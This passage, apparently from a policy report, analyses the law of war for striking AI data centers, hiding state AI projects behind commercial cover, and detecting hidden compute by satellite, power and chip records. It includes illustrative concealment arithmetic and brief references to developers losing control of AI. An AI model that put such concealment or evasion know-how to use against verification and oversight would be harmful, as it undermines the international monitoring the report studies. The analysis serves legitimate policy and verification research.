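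A site is a military objective only if the answers to the first two questions are both yes. Otherwise it is civilian, and nobody may attack it. For a data center that runs a model for choosing bombing targets, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. For one that only trained such a model in the past, the answer is no, according to Just Security. The legal case for a strike can therefore weaken when training ends, and the chance of destroying the model also falls then.

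A commercial lab with no military users is a harder case, because the attacker would have to rely on the lab's purpose, meaning its intended future use. Just Security requires near certainty that the armed forces will use the site. *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at the US Military Academy, is more permissive. It argues that a contract for military use can be enough evidence, and that exceptionally powerful computers may qualify because of what they could do for an army. Neither test has an obvious place for the fear that a lab will lose control of its AI, which is a large part of the case for maiming attacks.

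### Which civilian harm counts

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must weigh harm to the civilian parts of a military objective. The military manuals of the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark treat an object with both military and civilian parts as a target in its entirety, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025). On this view, an attacker doesn't have to weigh the loss of civilian servers inside a targeted building. The other main view, held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is that the attacker must weigh it.

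Sources also disagree about what the first view leaves out. For example, a strike might cut a hospital off from its records, and patients might die as a result. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the first view ignores harm that comes from ending a target's civilian use. According to Just Security, an attacker must count foreseeable deaths of this kind under both views.

Inconvenience alone doesn't count. Under Just Security's analysis, people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The status of lost data is less clear. ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) notes that no treaty in this field explicitly mentions data, and UNIDIR (2026) describes both restrictive and expansive national positions on whether the law protects data as an object.

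Hosting services for hospitals and water systems gives an AI site much stronger legal protection than hosting taxi apps and online shops. But attackers seldom know which services run in which building, and a risk to patients can't deter them if they don't know about it. A state could announce that an AI site keeps hospitals running, but the announcement might later serve as evidence that the state was using patients as a shield.

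### What the defender owes its own civilians

Article 58 of the protocol requires states, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. McKenzie and Massingham, in *Taking care*, argue that designers of digital infrastructure must consider this duty. Much of it applies in peacetime, when governments and companies choose sites. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that these choices may determine how much danger civilians face once a war begins.

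Just Security describes three ways to comply. A state can keep military work out of civilian data centers, as South Korea does with a dedicated defense center. It can put military servers in separate modules, which Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If neither is feasible, it can at least avoid sharing facilities with critical services such as health and banking. Moffet and Travers (2026) argue more strictly in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that states have a duty to physically separate military and civilian work. UNIDIR leaves the question open.

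Article 51(7) also forbids states from using the "presence or movements" of civilians to shield a military objective. This wording fits data centers poorly, because the patients who depend on one may live hundreds of kilometers away. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share clouds risk using the population as a "digital shield", but don't settle whether the ban applies. A state that moved hospital records into a military AI site would more clearly violate Article 58. The attacker would still have to weigh civilian harm, so the records would still give the site some legal protection.

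### A tenth of a cloud region

Suppose two states are at war, and one has a cloud region of ten equal buildings that together draw 300 megawatts. Thirty of those megawatts power a military project that selects bombing targets and trains the next version of its model. The rest serve hospitals, banks and phone companies. The harm from a strike depends heavily on which buildings hold the project's servers.

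| Location of the project's 30 MW | Buildings to destroy to stop it | Civilian computing lost |
|---|---|---|
| All in one building | 1 | None |
| Half of each of two buildings | 2 | 30 MW |
| A tenth of each of the ten buildings | 10 | 270 MW |

Most lawyers would accept that an enemy may lawfully bomb a building used only for the project, depending on the danger to staff and neighbors. They would disagree much more about whether it may bomb facilities where the project's work is spread evenly among civilian services.

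The first dispute is whether the shared buildings are targets. A lawyer told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, each building as a whole can be a target. Moffet and Travers answer that a bomb can't single out the military servers, so the strike may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

Lawyers also disagree about how much military advantage an attacker gains by destroying one building, since the project would keep nine tenths of its computing. UNIDIR says the attacker must assess the advantage without regard to backups. Just Security considers the advantage definite but small, so it can justify only a little civilian harm. The Lieber Institute's article on dual-purpose objects suggests that copies elsewhere might remove the advantage altogether, in which case the building would not be a lawful target.

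Then the attacker has to weigh the harm, such as 20 patients it expects to die during the outage. Those deaths count under the broader readings of the law but not the narrowest. Even where they count, the law doesn't set how many patients' deaths would be justified by slowing a targeting system, so two honest commanders could reach opposite answers.

Backups for civilian services make those services a weaker shield against attack. If the hospitals can switch to another region within an hour, a strike will kill fewer patients and be easier to justify. A state that relied on the shield would therefore have a reason to leave its hospitals without backups, which is the reverse of what Article 58 calls for.

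### Civilian users in the strikes of 2026

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf despite their civilian use. Iranian state television said the aim was to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The laws of war require an attacker to establish that role before it strikes. Moffet and Travers consider the attacks likely war crimes, while Just Security finds too little public information to judge. Moffet and Travers also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5.

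There is no public evidence that the American military used the Gulf sites, and the United States generally requires cloud contractors to keep military data on American soil or on its bases. But Amazon supplies cloud services to the Pentagon, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the region's data centers dual-use. Lawfare observes that a perceived link to the military can endanger a company's sites even if the perception is wrong. Commingling is supposed to deter attack, but the suspicion of it may have attracted the attack in the Gulf.

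The Yandex strikes suggest that placing AI work among civilian services can also fail to deter an attacker that wants to retaliate in kind, because that attacker may see the disruption as a gain. DIESL reports that the outages reached digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

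Ukraine had been more open about such a motive in July, when its drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* reports that eight employees died. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied drone parts to the Russian military, but he also described the strikes as part of a campaign of "long-range sanctions", as Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* recounts. If Kyiv thought about Yandex in the same way, the company's millions of users made it a better target. Economic pain alone is not a military advantage under the usual reading of the law, but the law may not restrain a state under daily bombardment. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the strategist Phillips O'Brien (2026) expects attacks on data centers even in conflicts short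 of war.

These cases are weaker evidence about maiming attacks. Iran and Ukraine were each already at war, and neither is known to have been trying to stop an AI project. A state that wanted to disable a rival's project without starting a wider war would have more reason to avoid cutting off hospitals. Strikes that governments considered and rejected also leave little public trace, so the presence of civilian services may have prevented some attacks without the public knowing.

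### Cyberattacks on one workload

A cyberattack could in principle disable an AI project without disrupting civilian services in the same building. Cloud providers separate customers' accounts and storage, so an intruder with the project's passwords might delete its checkpoints without touching a hospital's records stored there. On the ICRC's view of proportionality, an attacker would have to consider a cyberattack before bombing a shared building, and use it if it were feasible and offered the same military advantage.

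How precise the attack is depends on what it disables:

- Tampering with the project's own files affects mainly the project.
- Malware in the cloud's shared management software can reach every customer.
- Shutting down the cooling or power stops everything in the building, much as a missile would.

In April 2024 Ukrainian hackers took down the Russian data center OwenCloud.ru and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. War on the Rocks reports that the attack disrupted the military and the aerospace, oil and gas, and telecommunications industries. Cyberattacks can also kill people. A Lieber Institute article on proportionality cites a June 2024 attack on systems that London hospitals used for blood services, which led to one death and 14 cases of moderate harm.

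The most precise attacks tend to be the easiest to recover from, because a project can restore lost files from an offline copy. To cause a delay of many months, the attacker would probably have to break in repeatedly or damage the chips, power or cooling. Damage to power or cooling would also hurt the other customers. Commingling is therefore a poor defense against quiet sabotage, but it may discourage attacks that do lasting damage.

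### Remote sites and separate projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of commingling. They want states to build large AI data centers in remote places, as the Cold War superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. They also want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary consumer services, with the help of inspections, so that rivals can spare the services. Both measures make a maiming attack less likely to grow into a larger war and easier for a rival to order, which suits a system that depends on believable threats. A state that mainly wanted to protect its own project would have little reason to adopt them unilaterally.

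Putting a data center far from homes protects people from an explosion, but they can still lose the services it runs. Moffet and Travers note that most data centers already stand in less populated industrial areas. The drone strike on Yandex's data center at Sasovo injured nobody, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), yet users far away lost services. Separating strategic AI workloads from civilian ones would help civilians more than moving the buildings.

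It would also be expensive, because developers can use the same chips for customers by day and research by night. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's customers need 100,000 chips for 12 hours a day and 40,000 for the other 12. A shared fleet leaves 60,000 chips free for research every night:

60,000 chips × 12 hours = 720,000 chip-hours a day

That equals 30,000 chips running around the clock. If the company had to do its research at a separate site, it would need to buy another 30,000 chips, while 60,000 at the first site sat idle each night.

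Hendrycks and colleagues also want to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, whereas Article 58 separates military from civilian work. A commercial lab could be close to superintelligence without having military customers, while an army's payroll software is harmless. A state could therefore comply fully with Article 58 and still leave the most dangerous project in the same buildings as a popular chatbot, on the same chips and under the same company's name.

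## Hiding a project behind civilian or commercial work

A company that runs a popular chatbot could also train a secret model for its government. Its data centers would look the same from outside, so they would need no disguise.

### What a project can hide

A state may want to hide that a facility exists, who uses it, what it computes, or how capable the resulting model is. The facility's existence is the hardest of these to hide, at least for a frontier project. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements on AI, satellite images reliably reveal undisguised data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts. New Carlisle, the largest AI site, draws over a hundred times as much.

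A data center's user is easier to hide than its owner. Permits and company documents often show who owns the site, but contracts with customers are usually private. The computation is also fairly easy to hide, because the network traffic typical of a training run stays inside the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that training can usually be distinguished from inference with a power meter at the site, but the readings can't show what the model is for.

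An AI system's capabilities may leave no outward trace. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the explosion. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, doubts that any comparable evidence will reveal the first superintelligence.

A large commercial site can hide work that would be conspicuous on its own. A secret training run on a twentieth of New Carlisle's chips would draw about 52 megawatts and be hard to distinguish from the company's other work there. A separate building drawing that much power would be five times the size that satellites can reliably detect. A state might not even need a separate run, since it could take a model the company had trained openly for its customers and adapt it for military use at much lower cost.

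### Forms of cover

A state can secretly be a private company's customer or owner. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged the machines so that they could read the messages, and most of the staff didn't know.

Many ties between AI companies and armed forces are public. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI, and that Communist Party officials promoted it. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Norinco may not have needed the company's help. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes a broader effort to use civilian AI in the Chinese military. When such ties are common, a rival that finds another one learns little about hidden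 projects.

A shared cloud hides a project among other customers, whose presence may also discourage an attack. The provider knows how many chips a customer rents but often doesn't know what the customer does with them. For example, an Israeli intelligence unit stored phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft acted against the unit only after journalists reported this.

A research institute has an obvious reason to employ scientists and buy computers, so a state that wanted to hide an AI project could run it in an institute described as a center for medical research. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, by contrast, advertises its aim. CSET, the Georgetown University research center, reports that the institute's head compared the project's importance to that of China's nuclear weapons and satellite programs.

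A military base has guards, fences and a ready excuse for turning visitors away, but rivals already watch such bases and may bomb them in an ordinary war. An operator could also hide part of a site it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data center designs for hidden rooms that could hold extra chips.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. At the time, it was starting a massive expansion of its own program, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization for medicines and vaccines that the government created in 1973.

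Perhaps 15% of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was real civilian research, which gave them a cover story for the local population. Most employees heard only the civilian explanation. Others learned that their institute was developing defenses against biological weapons, and a very small group knew that it was developing the weapons themselves. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had the highest clearance, which gave them this knowledge, although one senior scientist later suggested that anyone but a complete novice would have guessed the institute's real purpose.

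Even a laboratory's director could at first be misled about its purpose. According to The Guardian (2001), the defense ministry offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 staff, supposedly for basic research. He realized its real purpose only after the laboratory was running.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and they were still defending that story to American scientists in 1988. The Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed a program that, according to FAS, was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

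The program continued after his defection. When the United States and Britain protested privately in 1990, Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the Soviet Union had such weapons, although an adviser had sent him a memo describing the program. Foreign inspectors visited in 1991, and their hosts lied to them. In April 1992, Boris Yeltsin ordered the work to stop.

The most worrying part of this history for an AI project is that the buildings were never secret. Foreign governments could photograph them for years, but did not learn their purpose until someone who had run one of them explained it.

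### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project tried to hide almost everything. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, did not appear on maps, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how families arrived there under code names. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

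Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, yet most of the American public learned of the bomb only when the government announced it. The Soviet Union knew much earlier. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and others at Los Alamos passed it secrets, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. The secrecy itself also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to warn him.

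| Secret | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat's weapons work | 16 years, despite suspicions | A defector |
| The Manhattan Project, from the American public | 3 years | The government's announcement |
| The Manhattan Project, from the Soviet Union | Never fully secret | Spies |
| The CIA's ownership of Crypto AG | 50 years, despite suspicions | Journalists with leaked documents |

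### How many people have to know

A simple formula shows why Biopreparat told so few people the truth. If each of *N* informed people has an independent chance *p* of exposing the secret each year, then after *t* years

P(the secret holds) = (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

If each informed person has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, a secret known to 30 people has a 62% chance of lasting 16 years, while one known to 4,200 has a 1.5% chance of lasting one year. These numbers are only illustrative, and a leak exposes the project only if someone believes it.

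An AI project may not need to stay secret for long. If 500 people know about a secret 100-day training run, the chance that nobody exposes it during the run is 87%. If they also have to keep quiet through two years of construction beforehand, the chance falls to about 32%. Commercial cover avoids this added risk, because a company can build the data center openly and tell people about the secret work only when it begins. Most of the engineers may never need to know about the secret work, because training a large model is their normal job.

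### Models that developers do not release

A developer can hide a model's capability by not releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Leading developers still have stronger models than the ones they sell, and their reasons can be ordinary, such as safety testing or the cost of serving millions of users. A rival that judges these developers by their public products will underestimate them.

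The gap can be large in a fast-moving field. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, then seven months after finishing a model, a developer at the frontier could be training a successor with

5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6

times as much computing. MAIM's clearest trigger, an intelligence recursion, would probably begin with unreleased models, so a rival could miss it while watching every product launch.

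A rival may also overestimate what it can't see. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, who assumes that China's best AI is "behind the curtain" and thinks Americans should always do the same. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how good the hidden models are. Many Chinese developers have published the weights of strong models, so outsiders can at least estimate the minimum that China is capable of. That could change if Beijing took control of releasing the country's most capable models, a possibility that ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes.

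### The theory about Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex of about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometers) in western Beijing. US intelligence believes it will be a wartime command center, according to Report's summary of the story, *China building huge new wartime military command center in Beijing* (2025).

The suggestion that the complex might house an AI project seems to come from Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He mentioned it in half a sentence of *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), published on August 1, and made the full case in a post titled *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans at a wide range of tasks. The post probably first appeared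 in China-Russia Report, the newsletter he edits. It must be later than the article because it refers to his appearance on the August 14 War on the Rocks podcast episode *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (2025).

Webster argues that the site is big enough for a huge data center, shows signs of underground construction, and has a military purpose that explains the secrecy. A nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, based on what he calls a "preliminary, non-specialist review". He adds that China would hide evidence of any such program. That is true, but it means that finding nothing could never count against the theory.

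His size comparison is misleading. He compares the Beijing complex's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for a campus Meta is building in Louisiana, but 92 acres is roughly the planned floor area of Meta's buildings (4 million square feet). Meta's land covers about 2,250 acres, which makes the site about 50% larger than the Beijing complex.

The lake would be a poor disguise for a gigawatt of heat. A warm lake loses very roughly 40 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius above its natural temperature. If the data center warmed the water by 10°C, it would need a surface of

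1,000,000,000 W ÷ (40 W/m² per °C × 10°C) = 2.5 million m²

or 2.5 square kilometers. A lake 10 degrees warmer than its neighbors would stand out in infrared images, and it would probably stay free of ice through the Beijing winter.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that methods for finding underground sites may not distinguish data centers from other construction.

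Specialists also disagree about whether China's leaders would want such a project. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top priority of the Communist Party. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defense think tank CNAS, argues that AGI is becoming more important to Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's.

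Even if China has a secret AGI project, this complex would be an odd place for it, because American intelligence analysts already study the site and an ordinary commercial data center would attract far less suspicion. A command center would explain the site's known features well enough, so the theory that it houses an AI project remains speculation.

### What secrecy costs

Secret projects have trouble recruiting because they can't advertise their real work, and researchers who join may have to stop publishing. Hiring famous scientists is risky because their disappearance from public research is a clue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies look for covert projects by first identifying the people and organizations likely to take part. A project can recruit under false pretenses, as Pasechnik's did, but the people it deceived may defect.

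Secrecy can also slow the supply of equipment, especially if a project has to split its orders among several buyers. At the growth rate above, a training run large enough to match today's record would be only a fifth the size of the new record if it were delayed by a year. Commercial cover avoids most of this delay, because a cloud company has an ordinary reason to order 100,000 chips.

Mistakes are harder to catch when few people are allowed to know about the work. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge were handling the material in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Nobody had told them what it was for, and Los Alamos had to insist that they learn enough to work safely. A secret AI project would likewise go without the outside researchers who find flaws in released models. This is especially dangerous if the developers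 might lose control of what they build.

If a state is caught hiding a program, others may distrust it for decades. Russia never fully accounted for the Soviet biological program or opened its main military institutes to Western inspectors, and the United States still accuses it of having an offensive program. Iraq hid its biological weapons program from inspectors until 1995. By 2003 it had no stockpiles left, but the American and British governments did not believe its denials and invaded. If a rival found a state's AI project hidden in a commercial data center, it might start to suspect every large commercial data center in that country.

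## How hidden or dispersed projects can be detected

Satellites can find a data center's buildings, heat and electricity data can show that it is running, and sales records can show where chips went. To learn what a model is for or how good it is, a rival usually needs a spy, a defector or access to the developer's computers.

### Satellite photographs

Epoch AI has the most fully documented public method. According to its *Methodology*, the search for a site usually starts with news, company announcements or social media, then moves to images. For example, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked for freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they matched Amazon's in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation.

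Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Identifying equipment requires pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and identifying the small fans on some chillers requires less than 30 centimeters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study tracks a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August. Such images could also reveal that a state was still building after it claimed to have paused construction.

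Epoch AI then estimates the power of the computing hardware from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Other estimates are rougher. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate, though Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 140 megawatts, the true figure would then usually be between 100 and 196. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists gives a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts based on Epoch AI's method, compared with a published figure of 300.

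Mistaking one kind of cooler for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small to use that much power. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images, company statements and data on chips to estimate the size of a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

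### Recognizing a site and finding one

Analysts can recognize much smaller data centers than they can reliably find. *How to Catch a GPU* sets the lower limit for satellite detection at 10 megawatts, based mainly on results from a program that classifies images of buildings. The program identified every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The limit also has a physical basis, since large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts and a row of them looks odd beside a 2,000-square-meter building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits in a shipping container.

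Finding an unknown site means searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite photographs alone are enough to find even the largest sites, because many big buildings look alike. As an example with invented numbers, if a program wrongly flagged 1% of a country's 500,000 large industrial buildings, analysts would have 5,000 false leads to check.

Epoch AI says it may miss sites under 100 megawatts, and that these could add up to a lot of computing. Its database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%. A year earlier it covered 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the computing missing from the database is probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites in the United States and mostly leaves out those that opened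 before 2024. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts, so they can probably detect smaller sites, but they don't publish their detection limits.

### Heat, electricity and fuel

Thermal images can show whether a finished data center is running. In January 2026 the company SatVu released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. According to SatVu, which sells such images, it shows which chillers and transformers are active and which parts of the site are idle (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The mine is one of the largest in the country, so the example is weak evidence that the method works on small sites. Thermal images also don't show whether a site is a bitcoin mine or an AI cluster. A buried data center must still release its heat at the surface, but it can spread that heat through a large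 body of water.

Electricity records can reveal a large customer whose demand barely changes between day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide at the 10-megawatt scale, few enough to check one by one. Investigators would also have to rule out other steady users, such as factories and bitcoin mines (the US government has identified 137 such mines). A 0.1-megawatt data center is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary businesses. A government hiding a project can also order its utilities to withhold or falsify their records.

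A project can also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so covert generation on that scale may be possible. Diesel would be easier to notice, because a 140-megawatt site would burn about 840,000 liters a day, or 28 tanker truckloads. A gas pipeline avoids the tanker trucks, but the turbines stand outdoors. In April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had sought permits for only 15.

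### Counting the chips

Every hidden data center needs chips, so investigators can look for one by tracing chip sales. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is still uncomfortably high.

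Suppose that a country has bought a million chips and inspectors can't account for a tenth of them. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment:

100,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW

Cooling would add perhaps 20 to 40%. How easily a rival could find the chips depends on how many sites they occupy.

| Sites | Power per site | Chance of finding them by satellite |
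|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 MW | Good, unless the owner disguises or buries the site |
| 10 | 14 MW | Recognizable in a photograph, but easy to overlook in a search |
| 20 | 7 MW | Poor |
| 140 | 1 MW | Very poor |

Low-communication training could let many of these sites work on one model, but 100,000 H100s are no longer a frontier cluster. Running at 35% of their top speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 6% of what the world's largest training run probably takes in December 2026. The missing chips might also be broken, resold or still in their boxes, in which case there is no power draw to detect.

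Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news reports account for only about 300,000, so if the median is right, they miss more than half of the smuggled computing power.

Discrepancies in trade statistics can provide some evidence of hidden equipment shipments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The difference means that equipment probably moved, but it doesn't identify the building where the equipment went.

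Another check is to estimate how much computing a country's AI work requires. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches about 2.8 million H100-equivalents this way, compared with 2.7 million from counting chips. The agreement is encouraging, but the article calls the first figure less precise and says it involves a lot of guesswork. Even a 10% error would be 270,000 chips, nearly three times the missing batch in the example.

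Purchasing documents can reveal more about a project's purpose. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related notices that the Chinese military published over three years. The notices show the military buying advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American computing. A fully secret program would presumably not publish such notices.

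### Staff and spies

Data centers need people to build and repair them. Google's tests of distributed training assumed that each chip fails once a year. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 270 failures a day, though many would need only a restart. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies this hands-on work as the main obstacle to training on 100,000 chips underwater. A finished underwater site would be harder to detect than one under construction, but maintenance might still reveal it. The paper describes ordinary buildings as easier places to hide a project than the seabed or a mine, because technicians and delivery vans at an industrial building don't attract attention the way divers and ships at a remote stretch of sea do.

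Well-known scientists can also give a project away when they stop publishing, as happened in 1942. This clue is weaker for small projects and for companies that already keep their research private.

Espionage could expose a project of any size. A single well-placed engineer could also reveal its purpose and the quality of its models, which satellite images can't show. But recruiting such a source can take years, and there are few potential sources if few people know what the project really is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, expects Chinese labs to be much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own citizens.

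| Evidence | What it can establish | Smallest project it is likely to reveal | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, layout, rough power | About 10 MW at a known location; perhaps 100 MW in a wide search | Burial; ordinary-looking buildings |
| Thermal images | Which parts are running | Uncertain; the public example is a very large site | Cooling with river or sea water |
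| Grid data | A large, steady load | About 10 MW | Silent utilities; private power plants |
| Fuel deliveries | Power generation off the grid | Probably tens of megawatts | Pipelines; nuclear reactors |
| Chip records | Missing hardware | About a million chips worldwide, from public data | Smuggling; resale |
| Staff movements | Unusual recruitment or repair work | Probably hundreds of people | Commercial cover |
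| Espionage | Purpose and capability | No fixed minimum | Few informed people; double agents |

### How much an alarm should change a rival's mind

All this evidence can mislead. Suppose that a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden project. If there is one, its intelligence services have a 60% chance of raising an alarm. If there isn't, they have a 10% chance of raising one by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the project exists after an alarm is

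(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%

and if no alarm comes, it is

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 5%

An alarm quadruples the estimate to 40%, so six alarms in ten would still be false. That is a weak basis for bombing another country, and the alarm may not identify a building to bomb. But a frightened government could still judge a strike worthwhile. If it valued stopping the project at 100, expected a strike to work 80% of the time and put the harm from the resulting conflict at 30, the expected benefit of the strike would be 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32, slightly more than the harm.

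Looking for a second source would usually be wiser. A second alarm of the same quality would raise the chance to 80%, and a third to 96%. These figures hold only if the sources are independent, because two agencies that study the same photograph or rely on the same defector can make the same mistake.

Finding no sign of a hidden project is no reason to attack, but it is weaker evidence that none exists than it seems. It only halves the estimated probability of a hidden project, because the intelligence services miss four in ten. To bring that probability down to 1%, they would need about a 92% chance of detecting a project that exists.

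### How long secret nuclear sites lasted

For decades, states have tried to hide nuclear plants, and some of the best-known cases give a rough idea of how long they take to find.

| Site or program | Work began | Exposure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | 1958 | 1960 | Photographs and a visiting scientist's report |
| Electromagnetic enrichment, Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors after the Gulf War |
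| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An Iranian opposition group |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside, which Israel obtained |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | American, British and French intelligence |
| Enrichment hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to American scientists |

The average is about four years. Governments sometimes knew before the public did. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for several years. But a list of exposed sites leaves out any that nobody has found. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the same point about weapons programs in general, though it suggests that few have stayed secret, because states often want rivals to know about their weapons and new leaders sometimes reveal what old ones hid.

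Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than nuclear plants. The international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, but training an AI model produces no comparable shock wave.

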